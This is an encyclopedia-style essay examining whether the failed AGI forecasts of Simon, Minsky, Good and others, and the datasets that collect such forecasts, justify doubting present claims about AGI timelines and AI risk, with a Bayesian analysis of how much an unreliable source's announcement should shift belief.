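# Whether AI's history of overpromising is good evidence against present AGI and risk claims

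## The argument and the history behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and within a few years some of its leading figures were predicting machines as capable as the human mind, often within a generation. Those machines did not arrive on time. Many people now make the track-record argument, which is that AI researchers have talked like this before, so present claims that such a machine is close, or that it could be dangerous, deserve little belief.

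Muehlhauser (2016), who went through old AI forecasts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had met the argument in a compressed form: people have over-hyped AI again and again, so today's projections are probably too optimistic. Written out, it goes:

1. Experts in AI made confident predictions that human-level machines would arrive within a certain time.
2. Those predictions failed, and failed repeatedly.
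3. Today's claims come from the same kind of people, who reach them in the same way.
4. So today's claims are probably wrong too.

The first two lines are historical claims that anyone can check against what people wrote at the time. The word "probably" in the last line marks the argument as an induction. A client whose builder has missed four deadlines expects him to miss the fifth, and is usually right if the same builder is doing the same sort of job. The argument therefore depends largely on the word "same" in line 3, which can mean several things.

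Taken literally, the argument is about individuals who have been wrong before. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as one reason for doubt that some well-known people who now expect human-level AI early also expected it early in the past, and were wrong. This version can't draw on the failures of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, the most quoted optimists of the 1960s, because they are dead. Those older failures count only if today's optimists resemble the earlier ones in their position (they build the systems and need money or attention for them) or their method (they see one technique succeed at some tasks and extrapolate to all). The economist Robin Hanson drew a looser comparison in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He took an "outside view", which judges a case by similar past cases and sets its details aside, and thought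 the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to match people across nearly all intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition. Older writers used "human-level machine intelligence" to mean roughly the same thing. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of believers and sceptics, Fisher and Severini (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) cite that wording as one of many definitions that suit the people who wrote them, and conclude that the term has no precise meaning and refers to no imminent technology.

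The vagueness matters for the track-record argument because whether a prediction came true can depend on the definition used. A program that could do all of a lawyer's or a mathematician's thinking but could not lift a patient out of bed might meet Fisher and Severini's definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply after a disappointment. A risk claim is a claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The best-known example is the statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in late May 2023. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the present boom and who left Google that month. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks after the statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the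 world to take such warnings seriously.

### From Dartmouth to large language models

John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal, written with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that even this proposal involved overselling, because the phrase was a marketing term from its first use. On her account, it grouped different problems together for a funder and distanced the group from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

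Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when Simon, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good published their hopes for thinking machines. Two beliefs made those hopes look reasonable. Some researchers thought chess held the core of human intellect, so solving chess would mean solving thinking in general. Researchers also knew they did not understand how people think, but most expected to within a few years.

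Funders then began to cut their support. In 1966 the US government cancelled its funding of machine translation after an official committee found no useful results and none in prospect. Support for neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on the simplest kind in 1969. Around 1973 the US defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and the British government ended support at all but two universities after a report by James Lighthill.

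Many histories call this the first AI winter, though it was patchier than the name suggests. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, counts the decade from 1975 as boom years because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The histories that Muehlhauser read mostly agree, however, that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had seen how hard human-level intelligence would be to achieve and had grown careful about predicting it.

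The next boom was built on a narrower product, expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written down by interviewing human specialists. They began to save companies money, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion. The moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. The winter they feared came in the late 1980s, when expert systems fell short of their sellers' promises and customers and funders cut back.

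Muehlhauser doubts that the expert-system boom was about human-level AI. The excitement was about useful, narrow programs, and a search found only three individual forecasts of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992. Anyone who says that AGI predictions failed *repeatedly* therefore has to decide whether the expert-system bust counts as one of the failures. If it doesn't, the early record contains only one long disappointment, involving roughly one generation of researchers.

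Neural networks regained prominence in 2012. The roboticist Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "deep learning" networks, which had around twelve layers where earlier ones typically had two or three, unexpectedly beat many rival approaches to computer vision. In 2017 researchers published the transformer, the design engineers later used to build large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text. ChatGPT brought LLMs to the public at the end of 2022, and during 2023 they came to be accepted as the next big thing in AI.

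Progress since then has been quick. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a million-dollar award. By July of that year, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were earning revenue at a combined rate of $100 billion a year. As of December 2026, the boom that began with deep learning has run for fourteen years without a third AI winter.

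### Three conclusions from one record

People use this history to argue that AGI will not come soon, that present methods will never produce it, or that the public can ignore risk claims. None of these conclusions implies another. For instance, AGI could arrive soon through a new method, and AGI that arrived late could still be catastrophic.

The record of past forecasts is most directly relevant to the claim that AGI will not arrive soon, because many of those forecasts were also about dates. How fast measured abilities are growing and how much work remains also matter. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* cites past failures, the lack of a clear effect of AI on productivity, and stock prices, which do not seem to reflect an expectation of AGI within five years.

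Brooks (2017) argued that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and "again now", and that AGI was much further off than most pundits said. But he thought AGI was possible in principle, and that people were probably underestimating AI's long-term effects. A "strong" sceptic, in Fisher and Severini's terms, goes further and thinks nobody can make meaningful long-range forecasts of technology. Such a sceptic cannot consistently claim that AGI is a century away.

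The claim about present methods needs evidence of another sort, and its best-known defender supplies it. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in deep learning. Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day equal people in every domain. His quarrel is with the route, and he gives three reasons:

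- LLMs learn by predicting every detail of their input. That works for text, where the possible next words are finite in number, but nobody can compute useful probabilities over all the possible next frames of a video.
- A pure LLM has no world model, meaning an internal model that predicts the state of the world after a given action, so it cannot plan by trying out actions in advance.
- Developers improve LLMs partly with answers that human experts write, and there will always be unusual questions that the experts did not cover.

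These are claims about mechanisms, and whether they are true depends on what the systems turn out to do. Simon's 1950s mistakes about timing have almost no bearing on them. At most, the history shows that earlier popular techniques had limits their advocates did not foresee.

It also matters what "present methods" covers. LeCun grants that some systems now have an LLM produce many candidate answers while a second network rates them and picks the best, and he describes these as no longer pure LLMs. If they fall outside "present methods", the claim becomes easier to defend and says much less about the AI that companies are actually building. (Some philosophers go further than LeCun. John Searle and Colin McGinn argued in the 1980s that a machine could not have genuine intelligence whatever the method, and for that a list of missed deadlines is no evidence either way.)

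Those who dismiss risk claims mostly appeal to a different record, one of failed prophecies of doom. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) cites the fear after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war, and this century's alarm over terrorism. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) writes that technology companies have warned for years of mass job losses and imminent danger, and that none of it has happened. Jones calls these warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises how powerful the product is.

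Judging a risk claim requires knowing what a highly capable system could do against its makers' wishes, whether they could stop it, and how small a chance of disaster is worth guarding against. Brooks made an argument of this kind in 2017, when he wrote that a machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would also understand the trouble it was causing people. His argument may be mistaken, but it is about machines, whereas Mueller's and Jones's arguments are about the people who make predictions.

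Risk claims also tend to come as probabilities, which makes their track record hard to judge. Jones cites an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in roughly the next ten years. Even if that figure is right, there is a 90% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by about 2036. Mueller complains that the alarmists will then be able to say they were 90 percent right.

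### A user and a critic

Brooks uses the track-record argument very carefully. He has worked in AI since January 1976, and every New Year he publicly scores a set of dated predictions he made in 2018. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well but had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He writes that he has seen "a lot of hype and crash cycles" and calls the present one the craziest.

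Brooks thinks today's enthusiasts reason the same way as those in earlier cycles. In every cycle he has witnessed, enthusiasts assumed that one or two technologies would deliver every ability anyone could want, and this time the technologies are large models and humanoid robots. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he also explains why forecasts go wrong. He says that research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that forecasters err when they jump between that time scale and the quite different ones on which technologies develop and spread.

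Todd thinks recent history contradicts the usual complaint that AI forecasts overpromise. He reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had "expected AI to progress more slowly than it did". Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies, whom the track-record argument tells us to trust least, were too optimistic, but only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

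This directly challenges the idea that today's forecasters err as the founders did, though it covers a year and a half and doesn't cover the older record. Todd and Brooks also track different things. Todd mainly tracks test scores, mathematics and revenue, and he agrees that large effects on employment and economic output have not yet appeared. Much of Brooks's list concerns machines that have to work among people, such as a robot that carries a parcel from the van to the inside of the front door. He had hoped for a laboratory demonstration of one by about 2025, and in January 2026 he knew of none.

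## What was predicted and what came of it

The most often quoted failed forecasts come from Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. All three made optimistic forecasts whose dates passed without a human-level machine. But the quoted versions often leave out conditions and context, and Minsky said a journalist had made up the most famous one.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

In 1957 Simon gave a talk to specialists in operations research, the use of mathematics to help organisations make decisions. He had written it with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first AI programs. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs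 or of "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's blog post *1957* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, after forty years instead of the predicted ten. Computers have since proved important theorems, also long after the deadline. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that computers could do both, but badly underestimated how long it would take. Their prediction about psychology is so vague that it is hard to say whether it failed.

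None of the four is a prediction of AGI. For that, people quote another passage from the talk, in which Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks that next to the ten-year predictions it sounds like a hope for very general machines within a few decades. That seems a fair reading. Simon warned that working examples were "still very few". The ones he mentioned included a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs of theorems, and a computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers".

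Simon never took the predictions back. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He must have been judging their direction and not their timing, because anyone who had planned around the ten-year deadline would have judged them differently.

The other famous prediction comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future, in which Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this usually leave out his further claim that the division of labour would follow comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it is *relatively* best at. A manager who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him if her lead in managing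 is larger. Simon therefore expected people to keep jobs that involved handling rough and irregular surroundings, dealing with others face to face, and solving some kinds of problems that had no set procedure.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been predicting human-level machines. But the passage doesn't quite excuse Simon, because comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, and he wrote that "technologically" machines would be able to do any work, while "economically" people would still do some of it. The technological prediction had plainly failed by 1980, but the economic one did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's picture of the late twentieth-century economy held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI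 research.

Simon used nearly the same sentence in a 1965 book. AGIRecord, an online collection of failed forecasts, lists it under that later date in its entry *simon-1965*, with a deadline of 1985 and no mention of comparative advantage. A reader who sees both versions could easily count one prediction as two.

### Good and Minsky

Good revised his forecast in public several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not. This left up to a one-half chance that nobody would build it before 2059.

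In 1962 he predicted the year 1978 and a cost of 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion. He reasoned that human forms accounted for only a small part of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby, so the hard step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a larger one, and science would advance explosively.

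By 1965 Good was saying only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not before 2000. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his central estimate had moved sixteen years later. Good was learning that the problem was harder than he had thought, but he still underestimated it, and his last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

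Minsky's predictions differ a good deal in strength. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the prediction is hard to fault because he said only that it "may". In 1967 he made a stronger claim, with no such hedge. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is thirty years, he was wrong by 1997.

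John McCarthy's expectations in those years are known mainly secondhand. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that building one would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years".

### The *Life* magazine quotation

In November 1970 *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought this timetable somewhat wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years".

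Muehlhauser collected the evidence against Darrach's article. Two histories of AI report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky said Darrach had made it up. Bertram Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the Shakey team never gave him a demonstration because they were changing computers. Darrach nevertheless described the robot hurrying from office to office. He also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

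Minsky had an obvious motive to disown a forecast that embarrassed him, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky also recalled agreeing with McCarthy's saying that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981. So nobody can be sure what he thought in 1970. The sensible course is to give the 1970 quotation no weight. The case against Minsky doesn't depend on it, because he published the 1967 forecast under his own name.

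The forecast attributed to Minsky still circulates. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a 2026 list of 23 failed forecasts, includes it with a note that Minsky disputed its accuracy.

### What other researchers expected

Not everyone who worked on computers agreed with Simon and Minsky. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a director of research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs, and McCarthy called his general picture "almost completely false". Minsky then offered bets on how well an IBM computer of the day might eventually read print and handwriting. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..."

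Claude Shannon, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, called Pierce's position very sound. He thought that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that then existed. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was a long way off, if it ever came. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years for people and computers to think in partnership, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

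These are also only a handful of people, and most early papers on AI don't mention timing. Muehlhauser points out that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write their views down. The first real sample of opinion is a 1972 poll that Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered the question on timing, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

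Not everyone in the field was optimistic. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 answers to the timing question, with a median of 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The respondents had only five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, 63 people are far more than the eleven others with pre-1980 forecasts in the main collection of AI predictions. Grace argues that if the two groups disagree, the famous optimists are the outliers.

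The roughly 17 people who predicted 20 years or less were wrong by 1992. Those who predicted 50 years had until 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and how far off they were depends on the definition of AGI.

Michie wrote little about how the poll was done, and nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The poll also came sixteen years after Dartmouth, when many researchers had already been disappointed. It is therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI researchers have been saying "twenty years" ever since 1956, but only weak evidence against the idea that most of them were saying it in 1960.

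Michie's survey also included a question about danger. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered thought the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines was negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few overwhelming. Only about a quarter expected such machines within 20 years, so many of the worried respondents must have thought the danger was decades away. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a history of the period, describes the "Serbelloni group", which included Michie and McCarthy and met in the 1970s to address threats to humanity from machine intelligence.

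### A database of forecasts, and an error in it

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a literature search to look beyond famous quotations. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had conducted the search for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines.

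Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it a 50% probability, and the median expert if a source pooled several. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about partial or superintelligent AI. The procedure is reasonable but can distort the predictions. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart.

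Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two folk theories. One is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, soon enough to make their work seem important and late enough that nobody will check. They found some support for it. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence, and most of the predictions fell outside that range.

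The other theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions did not fit this pattern. Of the 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They also examined 15 predictions that had already failed and found that their time horizons were about as long as those of the rest. They inferred that recent forecasters might well be making the old mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasts with the same horizon can refer to different dates. "Twenty years" meant 1980 when someone said it in 1960 and 2030 when someone said it in 2010, so the later forecast could be right even though the earlier one was wrong.

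The finding most damaging to experts, that their predictions looked just like those of amateurs, turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, and treated only the predictions marked "expert authority" as expert. That label roughly meant an expert's unexplained intuition, so experts who gave reasons were counted as amateurs. Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others were counted in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert.

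Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that their broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting dates, still holds for other reasons. Experts disagree widely with one another, and many of their past predictions failed. Psychologists have also found that expert judgement is good mainly where people get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and people who predict AGI get almost no such feedback. That argument still holds, but it is a reason to distrust any confident date, whether early or late.

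Forecasters' predictions differ by occupation. The percentages below are Armstrong's, published with Grace's correction, and he warned that the data were very sparse. The median dates come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
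| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more, or because only optimists take up the work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* leans towards the second explanation and estimates that the bias makes AGI researchers' predictions up to about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, but says that expertise could also explain the gap.

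The fullest later reanalysis is AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It excludes duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions that one person made within ten years, adds a few missing predictions, and has 65 entries in total. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted about equally long waits. The founders' optimism was real and unusual, because all six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The data again did not support the Maes-Garreau law, since the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was practically zero.

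### Whose predictions get recorded

The cleaner database still contains only published forecasts that searchers found. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 entries to three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists co-founded MIRI, which had commissioned the search. Searchers with other acquaintances might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

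AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* also gives reasons to expect published predictions to be earlier than typical opinion in the field. People tend to announce surprising beliefs and keep ordinary ones to themselves, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Record-keepers can add to the bias. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the original dataset listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimated that such effects make the median predicted date less than a decade earlier. That is too little to explain away Simon's or Minsky's predictions, but it does make the published record look more optimistic than the field was.

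A more basic problem with lists of failures is how their entries are selected. Keenable's list includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed and that turned out wrong. It therefore excludes anyone who was right, as well as a scientist who said "more than fifty years" in 1972. All but one of the 23 forecasters predicted too early a date, but these criteria make such a result very likely. Keenable calls the list a curated sample, not a census, so readers who treat it as a failure rate are at fault. Only 11 of the 23 entries concern AGI or superintelligence. The others are about chess, self-driving cars, jobs and similar topics.

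### How many failures, and of what

The first premise of the track-record argument is true, since leading researchers did predict human-level machines that did not come on time. But the word "repeatedly" overstates how many independent failures there were. Simon and Minsky belonged to one small circle and shared the same assumptions about how quickly people would come to understand thought. In 1961 Minsky cited Simon's group as agreeing with him. Their forecasts are better counted as one failure than as several. Good argued along a different line, so his forecasts count as a second failure, although he published at least four dates. The minority in the 1972 poll who said 20 years or less might make a third, if they weren't just repeating what the founders had told them.

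The 1980s add very little to this record. Searchers found three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with the boom in expert systems. Journalists sometimes presented that boom as something grander. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quoted the scientist Patrick Winston, who was already worried that "romantic expectations" would end in disappointment.

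That makes two or three independent failures, nearly all from before 1973, and all were forecasts that AGI would arrive by a certain date. Simon's narrower prediction about chess came true late. No one in this early record predicted an AI catastrophe by a year that has since passed. Good described what would happen *after* someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and the 1972 respondents gave their views on an "ultimate" takeover with no date attached, so AGI arriving later than forecast would not refute either of them.

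## How far a failed prediction should lower belief in the next

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and then hears a researcher announce that it will. How far the reader should move depends on how much likelier the researcher was to say this if it is true than if it is false. That number is the announcement's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then takes one multiplication:

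*odds after the announcement = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A careful researcher might make such an announcement in 50% of the cases where it is true and 10% of the cases where it is false, which gives a ratio of 5. The odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%. A researcher who announces AGI at almost every opportunity might do so in 88% of the cases where it is true and 80% of the cases where it is false. The ratio is then 1.1, and the reader's belief should rise only to about 11%. (Legal scholars use the same ratio to measure how relevant a piece of evidence is at trial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes.)

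Failed predictions help the reader tell which of these researchers is speaking, so they change the ratio. The years without AGI are separate evidence, and they affect the 10%.

### What a discredited announcement is worth

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models that philosophers have built of how belief should respond to a source that may be unreliable. In the model of Bovens and Hartmann, a source either always tells the truth or answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. If *r* is the probability that the source is a truth-teller and the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio is (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*). Two-thirds trust gives a ratio of 5, and 5% trust gives 1.1. At zero trust the ratio is 1, and the reader's belief stays at its starting 10%. The ratio can't fall below 1, so in this model a bad record can at most make the announcement worthless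 as evidence.

The model is too strict for forecasting because its truth-tellers never make mistakes, so a single false report proves that the source was answering at random. Even a good forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each should expect about three of them not to happen.

In Olsson's model, a source can be anywhere from always wrong to always right. If the listener expects it to be right a fraction *m* of the time, the ratio is *m* / (1 − *m*). A source that is wrong two times out of three has a ratio of 0.5, so its announcement should lower belief from 10% to about 5%. Merdes and colleagues call such a source anti-reliable. For a stranger, *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) suggests assuming a reliability of about 0.66, because people would hardly bother to talk to one another if they weren't right more often than wrong.

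| Who makes the announcement | Likelihood ratio | Belief after it, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted source | 5 | 36% |
| A stranger, right 66% of the time | 1.9 | 18% |
| A discredited source | 1.1 | 11% |
| A source that answers at random | 1 | 10% |
| A source that is wrong two times out of three | 0.5 | 5% |

A high failure rate doesn't make a source anti-reliable, so AI's early optimists don't belong in the bottom row just because their dates passed without a human-level machine. A man in a desert who forecasts rain every morning will be wrong on almost every day of the year, but his forecast isn't evidence of dry weather, because he would have said the same thing on a wet day. His ratio is exactly 1, so his forecast leaves the chance of rain at the climate's base rate. Likewise, a researcher who says "within twenty years" in every decade gives us no evidence either way.

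### When a bad record counts against the claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made this point about flying saucers. Their many embarrassing believers are evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults, making such cults more common in a world without aliens.

The same test applies to AGI. Announcements that AGI is near would be evidence that it isn't only if people made them more often when it was far off than when it was close. That could happen if companies close to a breakthrough hid it from rivals, while companies in difficulty advertised to investors. But a list of missed deadlines doesn't show that companies behave this way, so anyone who counts the announcements as evidence against AGI being near has to argue separately that they do.

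*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, an online essay, quotes Yudkowsky's argument and says he put it too strongly. It gives a hypothetical example of two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One claims to have found that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The author would pay more attention to the second claim, because Mormons have a religious reason to make the first whether or not the evidence supports it. If it turned out that many Mormons also read the Zulu claim into their scripture, the author would be less interested in it and believe it less, but never less than before the archaeologist made it.

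The track-record argument can justify a large drop in belief. A reader who went from 10% to 36% because of an announcement, and then learned that the speaker had been announcing AGI for decades, should go back to about 11%. But a reader who ignored the announcement and stayed at 10% has no increase to reverse, so falling to 2% because of the speaker's bad record would be an overcorrection.

People seem to overcorrect for unreliable sources. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 99 people rated how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. For example, some were told that a clinical nurse specialist had said valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and others that a drug addict had said it. Across all the claims,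 a reliable source raised ratings by about 1.8 points and an unreliable one lowered them by about 0.7. In a repeat of the experiment with 79 people recruited online, unreliable sources lowered ratings by about 1.7 points.

This is more than a source that answers at random warrants. However, the participants were rating how convincing a claim was, not how probable. Some may also have reasonably inferred that if a remedy worked, they would have heard of it from a better source. So the experiments suggest that people treat a bad source's support for a claim as evidence against it, but don't prove that they are wrong to do so.

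Trust in a source also depends on what it says. In another of the experiments, people trusted a source less after it said something unexpected, although the repeat of that experiment was inconclusive. Bovens and Hartmann's model also implies that an unexpected claim should lower trust. In their model, a listener who gives AGI a 10% chance and thinks a researcher is two-thirds likely to be reliable should lower that second figure to 29% after the researcher says AGI is coming, before anyone can check the forecast. A sceptic can therefore count the same doubt twice, by distrusting a researcher because the forecast sounds absurd and then calling the forecast absurd because only untrustworthy people make it. Believers can make the opposite mistake by trusting whoever agrees with them.

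### Failures that share a cause

Several failures should count for more than one, but how much more depends on whether they were separate tests. Suppose a bad forecasting method fails twice as often as a good one, and a reader starts out undecided about which kind AI researchers use. One failure makes the odds 2 to 1 that the method is bad, a probability of 67%. Each further separate failure doubles the odds, so the probability rises to 80% after two failures and 89% after three. After eleven, the odds would be 2,048 to 1.

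Each doubling is justified only if the failure was an independent test. If eleven researchers all relied on the false assumption that people would soon understand how the mind works, their predictions were all going to fail, and the eleven failures are little more evidence than one.

Keenable's list of missed deadlines has eleven entries about AGI or superintelligence, while the early record contains only two or three independent failures. A reader who treats the eleven entries as separate tests will be almost certain that the method is bad, but two or three tests leave an 11% to 20% chance that it isn't. The same mistake can occur in formal models. Merdes and colleagues point out that people who use Olsson's model treat several reports as independent, even when they come from one source, because this makes the computation easier.

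The discount for shared causes applies equally to evidence that AGI is near. If three trusted researchers independently announced that it was, and each announcement had a likelihood ratio of 5, belief should rise from 10% to 93%. If all three relied on the same graph, belief should rise only to about 36%, as it would after one announcement. For the same reason, a hundred signatures on a statement add little if the signatories all base their views on the same three papers.

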